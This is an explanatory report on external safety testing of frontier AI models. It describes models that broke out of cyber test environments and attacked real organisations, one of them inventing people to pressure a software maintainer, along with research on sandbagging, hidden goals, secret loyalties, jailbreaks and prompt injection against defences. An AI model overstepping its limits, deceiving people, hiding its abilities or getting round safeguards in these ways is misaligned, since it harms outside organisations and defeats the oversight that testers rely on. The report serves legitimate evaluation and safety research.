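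Hurel and colleagues tried to map these risks. They held three workshops in late 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all. Google supported the work and has an interest in the result. They rated permission to change a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access, because someone could plant a backdoor or remove safeguards for every later user. Ordinary queries were among the least dangerous, though a competitor who collects enough of a model's answers can train a copy on them. The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues describe as indicative, and some of the attacks are still hypothetical.

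The main protection is to keep the weights on the developer's servers. Testers send their requests through an interface, which can also support some grey-box and white-box work. For example, the developer's computers could run a tester's fine-tuning job and return only the results. For more sensitive work, testers can visit the developer's offices and read documents in a supervised room. Audit trails record who opened which file or ran which operation. Developers can also give each tester only the permissions needed for the job, through accounts that expire automatically. Secure enclaves (protected areas of a computer) could give both sides more privacy, but they can be slow for large computations, and current versions need everyone online at the same time.

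In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model without adequate controls, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Once thousands of strangers had copied it, Meta could not recall it. If Meta had provided access through an interface instead, the researchers would not have had the weights.

The second leak happened in April 2026, when outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, described them as a handful of users in a private Discord chat who got in on the day Anthropic announced the model. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), they reportedly used details from another company's data breach and the credentials of a group member who worked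 for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. They kept using the model, though apparently not for hacking. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity went beyond the contractor's environment.

As far as anyone has reported, the weights were not taken, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access. But an interface doesn't stop an authorised person from sharing access with others. Hurel and colleagues recommend security keys, monitoring for unusual activity and a check on each evaluator's own security before access begins. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage the risks of access with measures that other industries already use. As the April leak showed, those measures need to be in place at every contractor too.

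Access also takes staff time. Engineers have to set up accounts and answer questions, and lawyers have to agree terms. A single point of contact and shared standards reduce how much the two sides have to negotiate each time. Longer tests may also delay a release. If the developer keeps improving its model during the 20 days, the version that the evaluators tested may differ considerably from the one that customers get. The evaluators would at least need time to repeat their most important tests on the final version.

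### When models under test reached real systems

Another hazard became clear in 2026, when several models attacked real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. To measure this ability, testers have to let a model try to hack, often with its cyber safeguards switched off. OpenAI disclosed the first case on 21 July. Its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment, and had then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

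OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. The models were playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in which a player breaks into a machine to retrieve hidden information. They were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but Irregular's test environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic.

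Claude Opus 4.7 used the connection to attack a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. The model then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

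Other developers had trouble in the same test environment. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had broken into a real website with the same name as a fictional target. Meta's model also compromised an outside organisation during tests with Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). A source told Axios that the companies hadn't fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards, so they had different expectations of how the tests would run (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*). The military testers' rules of engagement exist to prevent this kind of confusion. Anthropic's prompts had not specified which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

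UK AISI, by contrast, had deliberately connected the models to the internet so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. As a trusted partner, it could also switch off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models in late July. In ten of those runs, models took 19 actions against real people or organisations without AISI's authorisation. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

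The institute contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. Its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic, and nobody was watching the runs live for this kind of problem. Some tasks had faulty instructions that made them seem impossible within the rules, which may have pushed the models to look elsewhere. The faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation, since models also broke the rules in some runs with correct instructions. Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by a single agent, so they don't reliably show how often such behaviour would occur.

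The companies have disagreed about how much to blame the test environments. Irregular blamed the problem mainly on control of internet access and saw nothing notable in any particular model's behaviour. It said the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. The Record quoted a critic who complained that outsiders could not falsify anything in Irregular's account. In July, Anthropic also described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values, but changed its mind in September after further experiments.

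In those experiments, Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record and added clues that its surroundings were real. The model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm, but it continued the attack until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the task, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. These results suggest that the open connection was not the only cause. However, the simulation is an imperfect guide to real-world behavior, and Anthropic was studying its own product. It has since given METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks, which is twice as long as the Code recommends for an ordinary evaluation.

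The incidents show a risk of switching off safeguards to measure a model's full ability. Anthropic found that the classifiers on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the company's three main incidents. When testers remove that protection, the test environment has to provide an equivalent.

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and resumed them under new conditions, which it described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Testers should by default use a sealed environment with no internet access, and check that it is sealed before every evaluation. They should confirm that the task has a solution and tell the model which targets and actions the exercise permits. They should also instruct the model not to use the internet, rather than only telling it that it has no connection, which may be false. A live monitor should end any run that exceeds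 its limits. UK AISI is adding similar monitoring and tighter network controls.

A sealed environment makes a test safer but less realistic, because real attackers use the internet. Anthropic therefore allows exceptions if it and the testers can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves the permitted area. Anthropic also wants testers to have the model try to escape from the environment, under close supervision, before the evaluation begins. A team with four weeks could fit in this new check fairly easily, but a team with 72 hours would lose a good part of its testing time.

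## How much more testers find when they see inside the system

Developers who accept the costs and risks of access expect better evidence in return. The usual argument that they will get it comes from Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. It has three premises:

- Testers who see only outputs can try just a tiny sample of the possible inputs, and they have to guess which ones matter.
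- Some flaws leave no trace in a model's answers to ordinary inputs.
- A model's internals can expose these flaws.

Casper and colleagues concluded that deeper access makes tests more rigorous, even for a product whose customers will see only its outputs. They also wanted testers to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the developer built and tested the system.

Testers can try only a tiny fraction of a model's possible inputs. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible 20-token messages, far more than the number of particles in the known universe. Some flaws, such as backdoors, also leave no trace in the model's ordinary answers.

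It is less clear how well today's tools expose flaws through a model's internals. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may flatter its users' political views. Testers could compare the answers it gives conservatives and liberals. With access to the model's activations, they could also try to train a classifier that uses these to predict whether a user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier succeeds, the model seems to lack the information it would need to flatter users this way. But testers can't easily tell whether the information is missing or their classifier is too weak to find it.

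Casper and colleagues based their case on a review of earlier research and conceded that some attacks using only outputs were competitive against language models. Several teams have since varied testers' access in experiments. Their results show how much access adds, and how much depends on information, time or skill.

### Changing a model's weights

The strongest evidence that deeper access helps testers comes from experiments in which researchers altered the model itself. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight methods to make a small public model forget biology that could help someone cause harm. They saved eight versions from each method and added one that other researchers had published, for a total of 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge with 11 attacks, five that changed only the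 prompt and six that changed the model's weights or activations.

The original model answered 70% of the questions on a multiple-choice biology test correctly. The most successful method of forgetting lowered this to 26%, about what it would get by guessing. The best prompt attack raised the score only to 28%, so someone testing the model through prompts might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack raised the score to 66%.

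On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. UK AISI staff also contributed a prompt attack that they kept secret from the rest of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models.

Access is the best explanation for the difference. The researchers attacked the same models with the same goal, and tampering took less computation than the leading prompt attacks. Fine-tuning on biology papers probably recovered knowledge the models already had, though it could in principle have taught them new facts. It used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points.

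These results apply directly to models that people can download or fine-tune. If customers can only send prompts, testers need to know whether tampering predicts how well prompt attacks they haven't seen will work. Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually gives a cautious estimate, but tampering can greatly overstate the danger from prompts, as the gap between 66% and 28% shows.

Tampering also helped somewhat in forecasting how models would fare under prompt attacks. Some milder changes, such as further training on harmless text, tended to work best on the models most vulnerable to those attacks. When the researchers predicted each model's worst result under prompt attacks, adding tampering results to those from known prompt attacks raised the correlation between prediction and outcome from 0.77 to 0.83. The gain was modest, and all 65 models came from the same original. The team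 also ran jailbreak experiments on nine other models, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Tampering results tracked the results of one company's private attack well, but nine models were too few to show a reliable link with prompt attacks in general.

### Reading a model's activations

Testers can also read a model's internals without changing them. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) compares the value of this access with that of more data or computing power. One of its experiments tested how well probes could tell language models' lies from their honest replies. The score was the chance that a probe would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so guessing would score 0.5.

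Probes given only the text of 3,000 transcripts averaged 0.90, while those given just 100 transcripts and one layer of the model's activations averaged 0.92. So 30 times as much data didn't quite make up for the missing layer. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 to the score.

The benefit varied between models. Full access raised the score by 0.21 on a Mistral model, but by only 0.08 on a Gemma model, where the text alone already gave a score of 0.91. On the Mistral model, more data could also make up for the missing layers. Testers would benefit from checking how much a model's outputs already reveal before seeking deeper access.

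### Catching models that hide their abilities

In these experiments, researchers applied each method in a fixed way, but real testers have to choose their methods, interpret conflicting results and finish on time. UK AISI and its partners tested people under these conditions with an auditing game, in which one team hides something in a set of models and another team looks for it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two imitated a much weaker model unless the input contained a password. The other three performed at full ability, but two of those had odd habits that the red team had added to mislead the testers.

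A blue team of similar size had to work out which models were sandbagging. It first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run probes on activations. It then had another 80 person-hours, when it could also fine-tune the models. The table shows how confident the team was after each phase that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
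| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging only on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team judged only one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it even recommended Cedar as the only model fit for release. The rules rewarded confident accusations, so the team probably overstated its suspicions, but it still misjudged most of the models.

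In the first phase, the team had probes that read the models' internals as well as access to their outputs. The probes correctly gave Cedar consistently high deception scores on many tasks. But the team didn't trust the scores enough to act on them, partly because double negatives also set off the probes, and it had no good way to tell whether the scores were reliable. It relied mainly on transcripts and prompts. The prompts misled the team because unrelated text, including Bible verses, could improve honest models as much as sandbagging ones.

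The team fine-tuned Cedar on a single correct answer to a test question, and its scores rose sharply across several tasks, which revealed that it had been underperforming. The second phase also gave the team more time, but the new access was clearly what changed their minds about Cedar.

The team ran out of time to fine-tune Oak on a hacking exercise or to fine-tune Yew at all, which explains some of the remaining errors. When the researchers later trained Oak on one correct solution, its score on those exercises rose by 35 percentage points. The researchers think these extra tests would probably have corrected the verdicts on Oak and Yew, bringing the total to four correct out of five. But they already knew the answers by then, so this isn't strong evidence that the team would have succeeded.

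Fine-tuning also improved some honest models. One of them, Baobab, gained 10 percentage points on a difficult science test, so the team still suspected it of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore found it easier to remove sandbagging than to prove it had occurred. Removing it may be enough for a test of dangerous capabilities, because testers mainly need to know what the model can do at its best.

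Results from one blue team and a handful of models can't give reliable error rates. In an easier practice game with five other models, the team caught one of two sandbagging models and falsely accused none.

### Whether testers make good use of access

An earlier auditing game had a more encouraging result. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four teams different kinds of access to a model with a planted goal. Three teams found the goal, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored the model's answers. But the game included no models without a planted goal, so it didn't test whether the teams would report one that wasn't there. With only four teams, the effect of access is also hard to separate from differences in skill.

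An AI agent can repeat an audit with different tools while its skill stays the same. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, in 56 versions of a public model and trained the models not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could make ten guesses after each investigation, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

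With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. Its best results came from tools that used only the model's outputs. The most effective tool had the model continue a varied set of raw texts written by a second AI model, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. When the agent had the same method without the second model, it did no better than with chat, and in two thirds of those investigations it never tried the method. The gain here came from help with using the tool, which is closer to skill than to access.

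Tools that worked on model internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models that were easier to investigate, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models trained more strongly not to confess.

One planted behaviour was a bias against AI regulation. In one version of the model, the agent found this bias in one of 16 investigations when it could only chat with the model, and in eight when it could also see which concepts were active inside the model. With either of two tools that used only the model's outputs, it found the bias in 15. Another planted behaviour was to give Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. None of the internal tools helped the agent find this behaviour, but with a tool that used only outputs, it did so in nearly every investigation of two versions of the model.

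These results don't show that outsiders do as well as testers who have the developer's help. The best output-only tools needed more control over the model than a chat window gives, so a customer might not be able to use them. The agent also ran on a model far from the strongest available by late 2026. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help with their tools.

How much a tool helps also depends on the flaw. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes a similar experiment with medical models that had planted biases. Each of three internal tools helped an agent find racial bias when it used them alongside the models' outputs. But one of them, which alters activations to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction, lowered the agent's success rate at finding age bias by 21 percentage points.

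### Knowing how the system works

Testers may also succeed because they know more about what to look for. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of a public model to favour a particular politician. If a user held extreme views that would benefit the politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them. Otherwise, the models behaved normally. The behaviour appeared about 70% of the time in conversations designed to bring it out.

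Lamerton and Roger let auditors see only the models' outputs, but varied how much the auditors knew. Five standard techniques found nothing when the auditors knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty, or when they knew which kind of user would trigger it. Once the auditors knew the name of the politician the model was loyal to, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of attempts. The auditors' access stayed the same, so the added information caused the improvement.

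Access to the training data was more useful. Lamerton and Roger made further versions of the model with smaller shares of harmful training data, then had an AI model rate how worrying each conversation was in samples of 100 from the training data. When one in eight conversations was harmful, five of the seven given the highest rating were harmful. When one in 32 was harmful, one of the three given the highest rating was harmful. Even one such example would give auditors a reason to investigate, though a careful attacker might be able to disguise the data.

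Attackers can also benefit from information about a system's defences. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Those tests had typically used fixed collections of old attacks, or automated attacks that weren't designed for the defence being tested. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and used feedback to improve them. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against one defence for AI agents, the success rate was 2% in the original test and 96% in the new one.

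This large difference doesn't measure the value of access, because Nasr and colleagues also used different methods and much more computing power. In tests of several classifiers, their attack could also use confidence scores, which an ordinary customer wouldn't see.

Their test of a defence called MELON isolates the effect of information better. MELON checks whether an agent would take the same action without the user's real request, which would suggest that someone had hijacked it. An automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of this design and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it. Knowing the design therefore cut the attack's failure rate from 24% to 5%, but MELON was already weak against an attacker who didn't know it.

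Skill and persistence can also make up for limited access. Nasr and colleagues held an online contest with more than 500 participants, who had little information about the defences and limited feedback. On a selected set of tasks, the participants together broke every defence, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. That many people can try far more ideas than an ordinary test team, so the contest doesn't show that a few testers could do without access.

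The same experiments weaken one part of Casper and colleagues' case, their expectation that gradients would produce stronger attacks. Nasr and colleagues found gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally preferred methods that work directly on text. They still advise companies to tell human red-teamers about every defence in the system. Security researchers usually assume that an attacker knows the design, so that a system's safety doesn't depend on keeping the design secret.

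### Direct evidence and false alarms

A tester who changes a model's weights is no longer testing the product customers use. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every audit should include black-box access, because outputs show how the actual system behaves. They compare testing outputs to crash-testing a car. Training data and design documents give less conclusive evidence, since models trained on the same data can behave very differently. Auditors can also run the same output tests on many models and easily repeat them after an update.

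Cen and Alur argue for a minimum level of access and accept that some audits need more. A tester who has the weights can still study the outputs. But their argument does limit what internal evidence can prove, because when a fine-tuned model gives dangerous help, that doesn't show that a customer could get the same help from the released product.

Outputs can mislead testers too. According to *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026), there is growing evidence that capable models can recognise tests and behave better during them, although Cen and Alur say that a black-box audit is guaranteed to reflect how an AI system would behave in practice. The 2026 paper recommends checking whether a probe of a model's activations can distinguish tests from real use. A successful probe would show that the model has this information, but not that the information changes its behaviour. The paper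 still treats output tests as indispensable.

Both kinds of evidence produce false alarms. In *AuditBench*, an internal tool meant to make models more honest often made them report faults they didn't have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. In UK AISI's game, transcripts and prompts caused most of the false accusations.

Besides repeating their tests, testers can guard against such errors by treating an internal signal as a lead and checking the model's outputs for the behaviour. The *AuditBench* agent did this with the bias against AI regulation. The internal tool pointed to concepts related to regulation, and the agent then asked the model about AI policy until the bias appeared in its answers.

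Most of these experiments used flaws that researchers had planted, since they needed to know the right answer to score the testers. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that tools may help less with behaviours that arise naturally than with planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues think that planted flaws may be easier to find, because the training that plants them changes only a small and fairly readable part of the model. However, UK AISI's sandbagging models could be harder to catch than models that learn to sandbag by accident, because the red team designed them to fool the testers.

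## Finding and fixing flaws together with the developer

Researchers can score testers by planting flaws for them to find, but developers need to know about the flaws their systems already have. The best-documented efforts to find these with a developer's help are those that OpenAI and Anthropic described on 12 September 2025, after UK AISI and CAISI had spent months attacking their systems. Both companies worked with the institutes in repeated rounds, in which the testers attacked a prototype and reported which attacks worked, the developer changed its safeguards, and the testers attacked the new version.

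### UK AISI and OpenAI's biological safeguards

In May 2025, UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse to look for universal jailbreaks. Its team included experts in attacking AI systems and in biosecurity. The work continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, because OpenAI had set it up as a continuing effort and not as a check before one launch.

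OpenAI gave the team helpful-only models, unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, and its internal guidance on biological misuse. The team could also read the chain of thought of OpenAI's safety monitors, the models that check conversations for signs of misuse. When an attack failed, a tester could see why the monitor had flagged it.

OpenAI switched off some safeguards so that the team could test others separately, and it built special configurations of the system in response to the team's results. The two sides met about once a week, and OpenAI's technical staff joined to work on specific problems.

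UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by making engineering changes to its products and to others by correcting how it enforced its policies. In some cases it trained its classifiers further on particular weak points.

Some of the flaws lay in the product's settings, which let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. Better classifier training may not fix these flaws, because a classifier can't flag text that never reaches it. The team found them by testing the product end to end.

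According to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the full moderation system substantially stronger by the end of this period. The team could still develop universal jailbreaks that evaded the whole system, but doing so took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI concluded that its monitoring would probably detect a malicious user doing the same work and eventually lead to a ban.

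### CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent

CAISI tested whether an outsider could hijack ChatGPT Agent while it was working for a user. Early access to the product helped the team learn how the system's parts worked together. The team then attacked the released version, using ChatGPT Agent itself to help search for flaws.

At first the team thought the two software flaws it had found were useless to an attacker because of other protections in the product. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributed this misjudgement to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI's own account attributes it to CAISI. The team later found that it could get past those protections by also hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time, which is enough for an attacker who can try again or target many users. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed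 the problem within one business day.

Either half of this attack might have looked minor alone. A conventional security team could reasonably have given the two software flaws a low priority, and a team that tested only the model's behaviour would probably have missed them. Much of the credit for finding the attack goes to the CAISI team's expertise in both cybersecurity and AI agents. OpenAI's help seems to have mattered most at the beginning, when the testers were learning the architecture, and at the end, when engineers were ready to act on the report.

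### The institutes and Anthropic's classifiers

Both institutes tested several versions of Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's system for spotting and preventing jailbreaks, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. They kept finding flaws afterwards.

Anthropic gave the testers versions of its models that ranged from unprotected to fully guarded. They could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences. They could also see live classifier scores. Anthropic shared the design of its safeguards, its records of known vulnerabilities, and a detailed list of forbidden requests with the criteria for judging answers. During critical phases, the teams were in touch every day.

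The table shows the main flaws that Anthropic disclosed and how it responded.

| What the testers found | What Anthropic did |
| --- | --- |
| Prompt injections that misled early classifiers | Patched the weaknesses |
| A universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges | Restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness |
| Harmful requests in disguised form | Improved detection so that it would work whatever the disguise |
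| Universal jailbreaks tailored to Anthropic's defences | Made targeted improvements to its filters |
| A universal jailbreak that an automated system had developed from a weaker one | Was still using it to improve the safeguards in September 2025 |

The institutes also questioned Anthropic's wider plans, including how it monitors models after release and how quickly it can respond to problems. They pointed out where it might need more evidence for its assumptions about likely attackers. Someone who submitted a single jailbreak would have had little basis for such advice.

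### What the developers' help added

Anthropic reported that its documents helped the institutes concentrate their testing on valuable areas. Because Anthropic had shared its known vulnerabilities, for example, the institutes didn't need to spend time rediscovering them.

The testers worked faster because they could see scores and the monitors' reasoning. If OpenAI's account bans had been on, UK AISI might have spent much of its time replacing closed accounts, which would have taught it little about the classifiers. Regular meetings also shortened the wait between a report and a fix. A company can also act quickly on a report from a stranger, but it first has to check whether the flaw is real.

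Cooperation can also help a developer find the cause of a flaw. Suppose a customer discovers that the bookshop's chatbot will name the murderer if asked in verse. With only this evidence, the shop might just block rhymes. A tester who can see the spoiler classifier's scores might notice that it also gives low scores to song lyrics and film scripts. If the training records then show that the classifier was trained only on plain prose, the shop can fix the cause by retraining it on many kinds of text.

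Anthropic made a similar choice when it restructured its safeguards instead of blocking one jailbreak. It didn't explain how it traced the jailbreak to a broader weakness, so it's unclear how much inside access helped with the diagnosis. Its engineers might have reached the same conclusion from a detailed enough report by an outsider.

After a fix, the testers who found the original flaw are well placed to attack the new version. In the bookshop example, they would try limericks and lyrics first. Because UK AISI and CAISI had access to prototypes, they could often do this before customers depended on the new safeguards. But a team brings the same habits to each round, so a fix that stops it may not stop a team with different ideas.

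In Anthropic's experience, testers who work on a system over a long period learn it well enough to find more complex flaws. OpenAI likewise wrote that ongoing testing can go deeper than a one-off evaluation before release.

### Weighing the companies' accounts

Most of the evidence comes from the companies, which had an interest in showing that their products were becoming safer. AISI confirmed in a short post that both companies had given it in-depth access, including to non-public tools and details of safeguards, and that its evaluations had benefited. But it gave no findings and referred readers to the companies' posts. OpenAI's post describes AISI's favourable view of OpenAI's progress in OpenAI's words.

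The companies disclosed some embarrassing facts, such as the hijacking of ChatGPT Agent and a jailbreak serious enough to make Anthropic restructure its defences. This makes their accounts more credible, but they still chose what to include. OpenAI wrote that it had "triaged" UK AISI's reports and that some led to fixes, but it didn't say how many flaws it fixed or how serious they were. Anthropic gave no total for the vulnerabilities in its classifiers. Neither company published the hours that the government teams worked, so outsiders can't calculate how much effort it took to find a flaw.

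The engagements also had no control group. To measure what cooperation added, a developer could give the same prototype to two equally skilled teams for the same number of hours. One team would get documents, scores and weekly meetings, and the other an ordinary customer's account. Independent experts could then grade the findings without knowing which team had produced them.

Without such a comparison, it is hard to separate the effect of access from that of the testers' skill or the months they spent. Nasr and colleagues' experiment with the MELON defence makes it plausible that information helped, but it does not show how many of the dozen or more reports UK AISI would have produced without OpenAI's help.

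A better argument that OpenAI's safeguards improved is that UK AISI's testers were much more familiar with the system in August than in May, which should have made it easier to attack. If they still needed more sophisticated methods, the safeguards had probably become stronger. However, the safeguards may have improved mostly against this team's methods, since OpenAI used the team's jailbreaks to strengthen the monitors.

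An outside researcher, New York University doctoral student Md Raz, similarly told CyberScoop that commercial models were becoming harder to jailbreak with each release. He mentioned the years between GPT-4 and GPT-5, when OpenAI changed much more than the safeguards UK AISI tested, so his comment can't show what the joint work achieved.

The testers' advantages over real attackers affect some findings more than others:

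- An outsider might have come across the faulty product settings by accident, and no moderation flag would have warned OpenAI.
- CAISI attacked the released version of ChatGPT Agent, so its result is fairly close to what a skilled criminal could have achieved, although the criminal would have had to learn the architecture without early access.
- The jailbreaks tailored to Anthropic's defences may be further from a real attacker's reach, because the testers had design documents and live scores.

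A developer has reason to fix all of these flaws but shouldn't assume they are equally easy to find. It could at least ask someone with an ordinary account to try each finished attack on the public product. If the attack works there, customers are exposed to anyone who discovers it.

### Government testing partnerships in 2026

CAISI has since extended this kind of work to more companies, announcing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements, so all five developers it counted as major American labs were taking part.

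These agreements cover tests before and after release, as well as joint research. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 CAISI evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none. The agreements also support tests in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. One stated aim is to encourage "voluntary product improvements", so the company decides what to fix. The announcement didn't separate tests of capabilities from tests of safeguards, so the total doesn't show how often CAISI has repeated the cycle of finding and fixing flaws.

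CAISI is also looking for ways to make access less risky. In March 2026 it began working with the non-profit OpenMined on methods for evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

Microsoft announced agreements with UK AISI and CAISI on the same day. According to the AI Security Institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, Microsoft and the institute will develop ways to evaluate dangerous capabilities and test whether safeguards against them work. They will also study how chatbots interact with users in sensitive situations. With CAISI, Microsoft plans to develop shared datasets and procedures that make adversarial tests more systematic and easier to repeat.

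Microsoft promised in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* to share what it learns and apply it to its products. But neither Microsoft's announcement nor UK AISI's specified whether testers would get classifier scores, helpful-only models or design documents. The agreement could lead to collaboration as close as OpenAI's in 2025, or mainly to research on methods.

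UK AISI has also widened its work, signing a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025. Its posts show that by July 2026 one of its teams was attacking the monitors that AI companies use internally, and that the institute evaluated the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI that month.

Developers have become more cautious about the terms of access because models attacked real organisations during tests. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would review its procedures for outside testing, including when testers may connect a model to the internet and when they must stop a test (CyberScoop, *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks*).

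### The American framework for tests before release

President Trump ordered a more formal arrangement on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to those models, and this part of the order cannot be used to create a compulsory licence.

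Under the order, the government's access of up to 30 days comes before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", organisations that get it early to strengthen their cybersecurity. News reports generally described the 30 days as coming before the model's public release instead. If a developer gives these partners a model a month before everyone else, the government could see it about two months before the public does.

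The administration finished the framework by early August and previewed it to companies on 4 August. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended. By then the government had worked with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6, received early access to Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber, and helped Anthropic strengthen the security of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after restricting them in June.

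According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the framework was still confidential on 10 September, and companies didn't have to disclose whether they had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". He didn't say in the published remarks whether the reviewers had found any flaws or OpenAI had fixed them.

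The public part of the framework differs considerably from the 2025 engagements. UK AISI worked with OpenAI for at least three months, while the order sets a limit of 30 days. The order also focuses on what models can do and has no procedure for reporting a flaw in the safeguards and testing the repair. The confidential part may include such a procedure, and companies can still arrange longer work under their agreements with CAISI. But if measuring capabilities took all 30 days, reviewers would have no time to test a fix.

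### Access and staffing at the end of 2026

British access to American models depends partly on the US government. In September 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American authorities had judged them secure. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* linked this request to Anthropic's decision not to give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

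The administration reversed its position in October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported that developers could again share models early without coming into conflict with the White House. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, he was confident that UK AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models, but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology can't assume any such outcome is permanent. An interruption in access matters more to a long engagement than to a single test, because the testers may miss the version in which the developer tried to fix their last finding.

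Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, lost his job as director of the American institute four days after starting in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months. By November the institute had stopped publishing its research, and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former government officials told the Associated Press. Some critics fear political interference with the findings, while other observers think closer ties to the White House could bring the institute more money and influence. Congress has not given the institute a permanent legal basis, so a future administration could reorganise it again.

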